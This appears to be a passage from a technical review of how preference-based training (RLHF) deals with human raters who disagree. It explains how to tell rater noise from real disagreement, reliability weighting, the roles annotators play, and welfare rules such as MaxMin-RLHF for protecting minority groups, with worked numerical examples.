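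The result was sensitive to the cut-off. On a smaller set of prompts, the score was 0.314 with nothing skipped, 0.273 with 2% skipped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gain. The researchers also warn that the filter could remove cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses.

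Skipping a disputed item does not make the system neutral about it. If the company dropped all comparisons about the grant, its assistant would keep mentioning the grant as often as the starting model did. Removing raters is not neutral either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) studied ratings of harmful content and found that excluding the most inconsistent raters raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters' demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so this filter did not simply remove one social group. We still don't know whether the filter would improve a reward model.

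All of these methods require knowing why raters disagree before discounting the disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when comparisons can reveal the reason, since a split vote may reflect lasting differences between raters, or only that they had no preference but had to choose.

### Serious harm and bland answers

The best reason to be cautious when values conflict is that an average can accept serious harm to a few people in exchange for small gains to many. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer response A to response B, valuing them at 1 and 0.5, while the other 10% find A offensive. If the offended group values A at −10 and B at 0.5, averaging rejects A. If they value A at −3 instead, its average is 0.6, which beats B's 0.5. Minimax regret would still reject A, because the offended group would lose 3.5 if A were chosen, while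 the majority would lose only 0.5 if B were chosen.

An average based on comparison data is also likely to miss such harm, because raters' choices look almost the same whether a preference is strong or extreme. Telling a reward gap of 5 from a gap of 10 would take hundreds of comparisons, and the usual penalty on large weights pulls the estimate toward the smaller gap. Giving extra weight to the group that loses most can partly correct for this.

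That argument supports caution about harm, which is different from caution about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse whenever any user thinks it should. This policy depends on a direct judgment that a response is unsafe, so it needs no zero point. But it may score poorly in automated evaluations. When human raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request, an AI judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

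A penalty on spread, by contrast, favours answers that nobody feels strongly about. In the earlier example with three groups, long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and the medium summary is worth 1 to everyone. A penalty of 0.1 times the variance lowers the long and short summaries to 0.98, so the medium one scores highest. Minimax regret also selects the medium summary, whose maximum regret is 3, compared with 4 for the other two. Removing the zero points therefore does not remove the preference for compromise. People may accept a slightly dull summary, but this preference does more harm when advice matters a great deal to a small group and not at all to anyone else, because the advice's value to that group creates the spread.

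When the spread comes from estimation error, a developer can collect more comparisons until the penalty becomes negligible and good but unfamiliar responses get their full reward. Here the spread comes from disagreement among students, so more feedback would only give a more precise estimate of the variance of 19.36, and the penalty would remain. A company that omits the grant because its students disagree about it would therefore keep omitting it, however much it learned about what poor students need.

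## Telling noise from disagreement in rating data

To find out whether its students disagree about the grant, the company could ask some of them the same question twice. With only one anonymous answer per student, it cannot tell whether the students hold firm, opposing views or all share a mild preference. Students with a mild preference would contradict their earlier answers more often.

### What a second answer reveals

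Suppose a hundred raters compare $a$ with $b$, and each response gets fifty votes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* analyses three populations that would fit this result. In the first, every rater wavers between the two responses. In the second, half the raters firmly prefer $a$ and the other half firmly prefer $b$. In the third, no rater has a preference, but the form requires a choice.

| Population | Choose $a$ when asked once | Choose $a$ twice | Choose $b$ twice | Choose each once | Decline to choose, if allowed |
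|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Firm split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| No preference | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

An even split in votes can mean that raters firmly disagree or that they have no preference. Asking each rater the same question again identifies firm disagreement, and letting raters decline to answer identifies the lack of a preference. Uneven votes are ambiguous too. If 70% of raters choose $a$, as many as 60% might have no preference and be guessing, with half of them choosing $a$, provided the other 40% all choose $a$.

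Most real raters are neither perfectly firm nor perfectly random. Let $p$ be the probability that a given rater chooses $a$. Answers from two different raters conflict with probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[p](1-\mathbb{E}[p])$, and two answers from the same rater conflict with probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. The difference is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[p]\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

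If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the variance between raters is zero and all the disagreement is noise. In the grant example, two different students give conflicting answers 48.6% of the time, but a student who answers twice contradicts their first answer only 31.5% of the time. If all students shared one mild preference, both figures would be 48.6%. Asking a hundred students twice would usually be enough to distinguish a population with one shared preference from the one in the example.

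The formula assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, a random choice will look like a firm preference, so the company should leave some time between the questions. The experiments in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* use only simulated raters, which do not remember their earlier answers.

A second answer from each student shows that students differ, but not which response has the higher average reward. Suppose instead that half the students preferred omission by 1.97 and the other half preferred mentioning the grant by 0.88. They would choose omission and contradict themselves as often as the students in the original example. Yet omission would have the higher average reward by 0.54, whereas in the original example mentioning the grant has the higher average by 1.2. A third answer separates the two cases, because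 31% of the original students would choose omission all three times, compared with 35% of the students in the second case. If the company knows that there are exactly two groups, three answers per student are enough to work out the groups' sizes and choice probabilities.

### Different pairs and best-of-three questions

Asking each rater about two different pairs can reveal more than repeating one pair, provided that something connects the pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results from 2026, one by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis and the other by Ge and colleagues. Both assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume Bradley-Terry noise, while Ge and colleagues assume that raters make no mistakes. One comparison per rater is not enough to recover the whole distribution of raters' weights, but two are,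 under mild conditions on the distribution's structure.

The table above also illustrates the idea. Suppose each rater sees two prompts, each with a long and a short answer. If raters have firm and opposite tastes in length, those who choose the long answer to the first prompt will also choose the long answer to the second. If they are indifferent, their first choice will not predict their second. This test works only if each rater's taste in length is the same for both prompts. Someone who likes long recipes and short news summaries would appear inconsistent under a model with only one weight for length.

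Another option is to show raters three responses and ask for the best one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's values for the responses follow a joint bell curve, in which someone who values one response highly may tend to value another highly too. If short, medium and long summaries have the same average value, each wins half its comparisons with each of the others, whatever the correlations.

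| How people value the summaries | Each pairwise comparison | Short is best of three | Medium is best | Long is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three values are unrelated and vary equally | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Liking long means disliking short, with medium in between | 50–50 | about 50% | almost never | about 50% |

The researchers proved that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise results. Best-of-three choices determine both, apart from an arbitrary constant and scale. But these choices show how a person's values are related at one moment, so distinguishing lasting differences between people from one person's changing moods still requires asking the same person again.

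Repeated questions are useful only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person. HelpSteer2 does not include rater identifiers, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* used each rating's position in the list as a substitute. Other datasets identify their raters but seldom include two ratings of the same response by the same person.

Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which developers can record without asking raters anything extra. A faster choice may indicate a stronger preference. But response time also depends on how long the answers are and how quickly the rater reads, so a developer would have to adjust for both before using it to judge the strength of a preference.

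### Caring less or answering less carefully

None of these comparison designs can fully separate how much raters care from how carefully they answer. Suppose the poor students' answers are twenty times as noisy as everyone else's, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. Mentioning the grant is still worth 10 more to them than omitting it, but they now choose it with probability $\sigma(10/20)$, or 62%. A model that assumes equal noise for everyone would estimate this gap as 0.5 instead of 10. The average reward for mentioning the grant, relative to omitting it, would then fall from 1.2 to −0.7, even though no student's preferences have changed. Minimax regret would also switch to omission, as it did when a point of the poor students' reward counted for only a twentieth as much. Asking the same students again would not expose the mistake, because the poor students would contradict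 themselves 47% of the time, and so would careful students with a true gap of 0.5.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that variation in response length can also change the scale a model fits to comparisons, even when the strength of preference stays the same. The paper does not treat that scale as a measure of rater noise, because disagreement can also come from vague tasks or legitimate differences among raters.

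The company could add a calibration question that asks students to choose between a correct answer and the same answer with an obvious error. If the correct answer is worth 3 more to everyone, well-off students will choose it 95% of the time and the poor students only 54%. The company could infer that the poor students' answers are twenty times as noisy and multiply their fitted gap of 0.5 by twenty. But it would have to assume that both groups mind the error equally, and that students answer questions about errors as carelessly as questions about grants. More comparisons cannot establish the first assumption, which is a judgement about how to compare one group's interests with another's.

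### How consistent raters are

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people sometimes give answers without having an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, respondents' answers at different times were only weakly correlated. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two datasets of AI ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person rated two very similar exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

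In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. The researchers judged that 25 of these involved content that gave nobody a reason to have a preference. For example, one rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 involved competing considerations. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled value.

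Wording also affected scores in PluriHarms, where raters score how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore removes more of the people who see little harm, which is why it reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts in the result mentioned earlier. If inconsistent raters made errors equally in both directions, removing them would mainly make the results more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 13-point difference as directional bias in unreliable answers,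 though part of it may come from the scale, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In either case, the filter changes the balance of opinion as well as the amount of noise.

Raters can disagree consistently without having conflicting values, because they may interpret the question differently. One person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answer when asked again, so their difference will look like lasting disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for such differences in interpretation with interviews or with statistical tests of whether a question works differently in different groups.

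### Three raters per item

Many datasets collect a few ratings of each item from different people, which might be a way to measure disagreement. HateXplain contains about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the three did not all agree on 49% of training posts. In the test set, raters disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (43%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

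The researchers suspect that people draw the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Some of the pattern would appear even without such differences, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and raters can choose it by mistake in place of either one. The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, both raters had highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap makes it less likely that one of them had not read the post.

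Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to distinguish noise from real disagreement. Three raters will split 48% of the time if each has an 80% chance of calling a post hateful, and just as often if 80% of people would always call it hateful and 20% never would. Adding raters does not help if each answers once and researchers look at one post at a time. Since HateXplain tracks its raters across posts, a more direct test would be to check whether the same people repeatedly choose the stricter label when raters split.

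Modelling raters separately did not improve accuracy on disputed posts. A classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. A version with a separate output for each of 106 raters, averaged at the end, scored 83% and 54%. Both were scored on agreement with the majority, so a model would score lower for correctly learning a minority's view. Averaging the outputs also removes much of what the model learned about individuals.

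### Prompts with several acceptable answers

A split vote may also mean that both answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If raters had to choose one answer, the data would record the other as worse, even though both are acceptable.

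The 79% figure is weak evidence of why people accepted several responses. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some of the responses a single-winner rule would discard made sense from a particular local or cultural point of view.

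Raters can also estimate how other people would vote. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three people to predict how ten others would divide on each of 150 pairs of responses. The correlation between these estimates and the predictions of a widely used reward model was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several, such as a question about the best season. Asking for estimates costs less than polling ten people, but it depends on raters knowing what people unlike themselves want. Well-off students, for example, might not guess how much the grant matters to poor ones.

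Researchers can also read the disputed items and judge what divided the raters. Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes this way, using 100 disputes from each of two datasets. Three members of the team then labelled 50 new examples to check that they agreed. The team found that raters often disagreed even when both responses were refusals, because they wanted different kinds of refusal. Reading the items doesn't show whether the same raters would answer the same way a week later.

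### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can give inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* assumes that each comparison has one true preference, which may be a tie. For each possible true preference, it estimates how likely each rater is to give each answer. The algorithm alternates between inferring the true preferences from the raters' answers and re-estimating each rater's probabilities from those inferred preferences. A rater's reliability is their average probability of giving the correct answer.

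With this method, a Llama 3 model won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 43.7% after ordinary direct preference optimisation. The method also classified more comparisons as ties, raising their share from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. It drops ties from training, which the researchers see as removing ambiguous data. But if raters had firm and opposite preferences about some of those comparisons, the method discarded their disagreement instead of resolving it.

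The formulas can even reverse the votes of a consistent dissenter. Suppose most raters prefer longer answers and one person nearly always prefers shorter ones. The algorithm may estimate that this person chooses the wrong response 90% of the time. Under Bayes' theorem, each of their votes for a short answer then multiplies the odds that the long one is better by nine. The paper does not report any such case and attributes the very low reliability scores in MultiPref to people who had rated few comparisons. But an overall win rate would not reveal the problem, because it does not show how the responses changed for people in the minority.

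A developer could measure how often each rater gives the same rating when shown the same item again, instead of how often raters agree with each other, so that a consistent dissenter counts as fully reliable. But the harm ratings in PluriHarms show that weighting raters this way can still shift the result toward one side of a dispute.

### What the raters are there to do

Suppose the company has asked enough questions to know that a fifth of its students firmly disagree with the rest. Whether the minority's answers are errors depends on why the company asked the students. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to assess. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide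 how the system should behave.

| Raters' role | A rater contradicts their own earlier answer | A rater consistently disagrees with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Error | Error, unless the designers would agree with this rater |
| Evidence about a fact | Error | Probably an error, unless the rater knows more than the others |
| Evidence about a community's views | Error, or no settled view | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
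| Authority to decide | Error, or no settled view | A vote |

If the company has a written policy of telling students about financial aid and asks raters only to apply it, raters who prefer to omit the grant are making a mistake, even if they do so consistently. Whether the grant exists is also a question with a single correct answer. In both cases, the company can treat the spread in ratings as uncertainty about the correct answer, so a conservative rule at least addresses the right problem. If the company asks what students want, there is no single correct answer, so it can't treat the disagreement this way.

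The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a reasonable test when they apply the designers' standards or report a fact, but not when they represent a population or decide on its behalf. OpenAI's InstructGPT project screened out many applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This test suits raters who apply the designers' standards, and the researchers said they were training the model on their own preferences. The same test would defeat the purpose of a project meant to learn what the public thinks.

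Rules that make raters agree can also make them measure the wrong thing. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a study of television violence whose rules were so precise that coders agreed closely. The rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have.

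Vague instructions can make raters disagree consistently even if they all have the same values. When a project asks for responses that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some raters may apply what they take to be company policy, others their own standards and others those of their community. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why raters often agree so little. A clearer question could remove this disagreement, but collecting more answers or using a better aggregation rule would not.

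Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities. Designers could decide on tone themselves, ask knowledgeable people whether a medication dose is correct, and survey a community about what it finds offensive. For political controversies, Coyne favours giving raters authority, provided they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to follow their decisions. This does not settle how to combine the results when they conflict.

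Giving raters authority also does not settle how to count their votes. Coyne describes majority rule as the default, partly because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. If most questions that mattered to poor students divided the students by income, poor students would be in the same 20% minority each time and could not expect to win.

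## Estimating each group's reward, then applying a welfare rule

If the company knows which kind of student gave each answer, it can handle estimation error separately from disagreement between groups. It estimates each group's reward with a margin of error that shrinks as more students answer, and it is cautious only about that margin. It then combines the groups' rewards using an explicit welfare rule, such as the average, product or minimum.

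*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024, since revised) analyses this design for two equally large groups with opposite tastes.

| Response | First group | Second group | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The population splits evenly on every pair of responses, so all three have the same pooled reward, and chance variation in the data decides which one training favours. Their average rewards across the groups also tie, so averaging can't identify the compromise even when each group's rewards are known. Choosing the response with the highest product of the groups' rewards, or the highest minimum, selects B.

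As with conservative rules, the choice can depend on whether the rule scores single responses or whole policies. Zhong and colleagues combine each group's average reward over all prompts. Suppose the same three options came up on every prompt and B gave each group a reward of only 0.4. A policy that alternated between A and C would give each group an average reward of 0.5, so the product and the minimum would both rank it above always giving B. The same two rules would still select B if they were applied to each response separately.

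### Learning the groups' rewards together

A small group may supply too few comparisons to fit thousands of weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that the groups' rewards have a common structure. Group $m$'s reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with weights $\theta_m=U\alpha_m$. The matrix $U$ is the same for all groups, and its $r$ columns are directions that might correspond to length, formality and accuracy. The vector $\alpha_m$ represents how much group $m$ cares about each. With 4,096 features, 24 groups and three directions, there are 12,360 numbers to estimate instead of 98,304.

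The method has four steps:

1. Fit $U$ and every $\alpha_m$ together, choosing the values that make all the groups' recorded choices most probable.
2. Draw a confidence region around each group's fitted weights.
3. Score each policy by the lowest welfare that any weights in these regions allow.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Each group has a separate region, and all three welfare rules rise with each group's reward. Step 3 can therefore be done by finding a lower bound on each group's reward and then combining the bounds with the welfare rule. This applies to each group the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues used for a single reward.

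With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per group and $M$ is the number of groups. The bound is the same for the average, the product and the minimum. More groups help with the term that contains $d$, because they all contribute to estimating $U$. The factor $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's responses, and it takes its value from the group with the worst coverage. If groups supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of them. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the data on the least studied group. It also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so with 4,096 features every group would need many thousands of comparisons.

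In a simulation with 24 groups in three clusters, the joint method came closer to the best product of rewards than fitting each group separately. Pooled rewards left a large shortfall that more data did not remove, even when every group had equal weight in the fit. However, the simulated rewards had the shared structure that the method assumes, and each of the three prompts had only nine possible responses.

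### Where the zero points come from

The product and the minimum depend on the zero points of the groups' rewards, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. Zhong and colleagues fix them by assuming that each group's reward has the form $\theta_m^\top\phi+C_0$, where $\phi$ is the response's feature vector and $C_0$ is one constant for all groups, large enough to make every reward positive. They acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

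Suppose again that B is worth 0.4 to each group, and that there is only one prompt. The product is 0.16 for B and 0 for A. Adding 1 to every reward changes the products to 1.96 for B and 2 for A, so A now ranks above the compromise, B. As the added constant $C_0$ grows, the product ranks responses more and more like the sum.

Adding the same constant to every group's rewards cannot change how the minimum ranks responses, but adding different constants to different groups' rewards can, and these constants depend on the features. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to every response's features would leave each group's comparisons between responses unchanged, but it would shift group $m$'s rewards by $\theta_m^\top v$, which differs between groups. An arbitrary property of the network that computes the features could therefore determine which group counts as worst off.

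As an alternative, Zhong and colleagues mention multiplying together the groups' gains over a reference outcome. The unknown constants then cancel, but the result depends on which reference the developer chooses.

### Thin data on a minority

Caution about error can also undermine the welfare rule. Suppose two groups rate responses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 mean the same thing to both. The company has asked many people in the majority about responses X and Y, but few in the minority about Y.

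| Group | X: estimate | X: lower bound | Y: estimate | Y: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Minority | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 ± 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Lower of the two | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The minimum rule picks Y when applied to the estimates but X when applied to the lower bounds. The rule is meant to protect the minority, and the best available evidence is that the minority much prefers Y, but the minority gets X because the company knows too little about it. The product and the equally weighted average of the two groups' rewards also switch from Y to X.

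This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak when the data cover the best response poorly. The minimum rule would pick Y if the minority's margin on Y fell below 0.30. If margins are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, about 36% more answers would be enough, but a company that looked only at the final choice would not know to collect them.

Another remedy is to be cautious about how much reward each group could lose by not getting its preferred option, instead of how low its reward could be. If the company chooses X, the minority might give up as much as $0.90-0.25=0.65$. If it chooses Y, the majority gives up at most 0.24 and the minority at most 0.15. Minimax regret therefore selects Y despite the limited data.

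Sharing structure between groups helps least in cases like this. Zhong and colleagues' theory requires the groups' tastes, taken together, to vary substantially along every shared direction. If only one group in 24 cares about financial aid, the other 23 provide almost no information about how that group values it.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows each rater's group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the raters' comparisons, then trains the model to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off.

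They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights of the pooled reward and $\phi^*_u$ those of group $u$, which supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the data. Then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi^*_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more than two, $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ is from some group $j$ than the next-furthest group is. The pooled reward is therefore furthest from groups that are small and unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar lower bound on how far the trained policy falls short of a policy tailored to the group.

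The result shows that pooling misrepresents minorities, but it doesn't show that the minimum rule serves them better. The result's benchmark is a separate policy for each group, and MaxMin-RLHF, like pooling, produces only one policy. When two groups want opposite things, any single policy will fall short of that benchmark for at least one of them.

The method finds the groups by starting with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and taking a proximal policy optimisation step on that group's reward.

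The first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews. 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones, which is an easy case because a review can be both. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 to simulate raters with different tastes. When two groups had equal numbers of raters, a single reward model trained on both groups' choices correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. MaxMin-RLHF assigned all the raters to the correct groups after four rounds. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original model by each group's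 standard, for three pairs of groups.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Pooled reward, groups equal | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, ten to one | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The second group in each pair, which is the minority in the last row, does much better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the lopsided pooled reward. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from an even mix of raters, so the fair comparison is with the middle row, where it scores 1 to 8 points higher. Each evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, but none is convincing on its own.

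### Protecting the group with the worst fit

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to direct preference optimisation. They minimise the largest loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the policy's implicit reward predicts that group's choices. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies the sampled group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, so groups that the policy fits badly have more influence on later updates.

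One test of the method used Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country's most popular answer counted as better than a randomly chosen alternative. The method reduced the largest loss among the countries and raised accuracy for the worst-fitting country, mostly by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly from the start. In synthetic tests, it also did better than reweighting groups by size, which cannot correct for one group being harder to learn than another.

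These results are mainly about error rather than compromise between countries, because the method adds the group's identity to the prompt and the policy can learn a different answer for each country.

If the policy could not tell who was asking, the largest loss would be a strange measure of welfare. In the grant example, mentioning the grant more often than before training raises the well-off students' logistic loss above its starting value, and mentioning it less often does the same to the poor students' loss. The largest loss is therefore smallest at the starting point, so the assistant would keep mentioning the grant as often as it did before training, whether the poor students stood to gain 10 or 10,000. A group that answers at random also has a high loss that no training can reduce, so the algorithm could keep adding weight to people with no preference.

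### Between the average and the minimum

A developer does not have to choose between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine $N$ people's rewards for each response with the formula

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

For negative $\alpha$ this is the Kolm-Pollak form with $\alpha=-1/\beta$, which ranges from the average to the minimum. Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. For example, the rule should treat everyone alike, people who are indifferent between two options should not affect the choice between them, and moving reward from someone better off to someone worse off should not make things worse. Positive values of $\alpha$ violate this last requirement because they favour whoever gains most.

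These rules and the product all still depend on people's relative zero points. The product has the advantage that, if the zero points are known, multiplying one group's rewards by ten does not change which response wins, so it would not matter if one group answered more carelessly than another. The version by Zhong and colleagues loses this advantage because carelessness shrinks a group's fitted weights without shrinking $C_0$.

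Another option is to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare against a model that chooses at random between two responses, which fixes the zero points without using the raters' unknown constants. It then sets a floor for each person. The best policy under these floors is also the best policy for a weighted sum of everyone's rewards, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Setting the highest floor that everyone can reach at once gives the minimum rule.

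Floors work better when they apply to many questions together than to a single question. When the only question is whether to mention the grant, and no student may be worse off than under a coin toss, the assistant has to toss a coin. If each student may lose up to a fifth of the most they could gain relative to the coin toss, it can mention the grant 60% of the time. With many questions, it can mention the grant every time and compensate students who find this a nuisance through its answers to other questions.

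### Who decides what counts as a group

The result of a welfare rule can depend on how the groups are defined. Zhong and colleagues give every group equal weight whatever its size. With two groups of students, mentioning the grant is worth 4.5 on average, but if the company divides the well-off students into four groups of equal size, the average falls to 1.2. An average weighted by population is 1.2 either way. Under the minimum rule, dividing a group can lower a response's score but never raise it, because one of the new groups may fall below the old group's average and they can't all be above it. Merging groups can hide a minority that does worse than the rest.

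If the company infers the groups from the data, it doesn't have to decide which categories matter, but the algorithm separates people by whatever differs most in their answers. If each student answers 99 questions about style and one about the grant, the groups will probably reflect taste in style. Poor students would then be a minority within every group, and the company would again be pooling their answers with everyone else's.

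Park and colleagues prove that using more groups reduces the error from treating different people as alike but increases the error from having less data on each group. They also ran a test with five human raters who had each compared thousands of summaries of Reddit posts. With LLaMA 3 8B, separate rewards for two inferred groups or for each of the five raters predicted the raters' choices significantly better than one pooled reward. Both approaches worked better when the researchers trained part of the underlying network as well as the final weights. However, five raters are too few to represent a population.

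Clustering can also misplace people. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate rewards still raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. But the pooled baseline did worse than guessing, so much of this gain may come from its poor fit.

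Defenders of the design can answer that pooling is also a choice of groups, because it puts everyone in one group without anyone having to justify it. Zhong and colleagues treat the groups, their weights and whose preferences are admissible as decisions to make outside the algorithm. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly note that whoever sets the weights and floors holds considerable power, and that whoever chooses the raters in ordinary training already exercises this power.

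### What the minimum rule costs everyone else

In the example with thin data, suppose the estimates are exact and the minority is 20% of the population. Choosing Y instead of X raises each minority member's reward by 0.25 and lowers everyone else's by 0.20, so the average falls by 0.11. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and the population weights should choose X. Supporters of the minimum rule will reply that 0.30 is a bad result and 0.60 is tolerable, which is the kind of difference the rule is meant to account for.

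That reply is weaker when the worst-off group has little at stake. If we add a third group, 1% of the population, that rates X at 0.12 and Y at 0.10, the minimum rule now selects X because this group rates it 0.02 higher, even though the larger minority loses 0.25. A group that dislikes every available answer can control the result on any question. The product is less vulnerable and still selects Y (0.033 against 0.029), even when it gives all three groups equal weight.

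Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Without floors, some people ended up worse off than under random choice, whether the model followed the average or the pooled reward. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. The loss came from a small number of people whose floors constrained the policy. A developer can find these people and check whether they face real harm, hold extreme views or merely have badly estimated preferences. The study described each person's preferences with 15 features, so some apparent outliers may be people whom those features describe poorly.

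Ramesh and colleagues accept that protecting only the worst-off group may be too conservative. They offer a parameter that balances that group's loss against the average loss, but leave open how to set it.

### Misreporting

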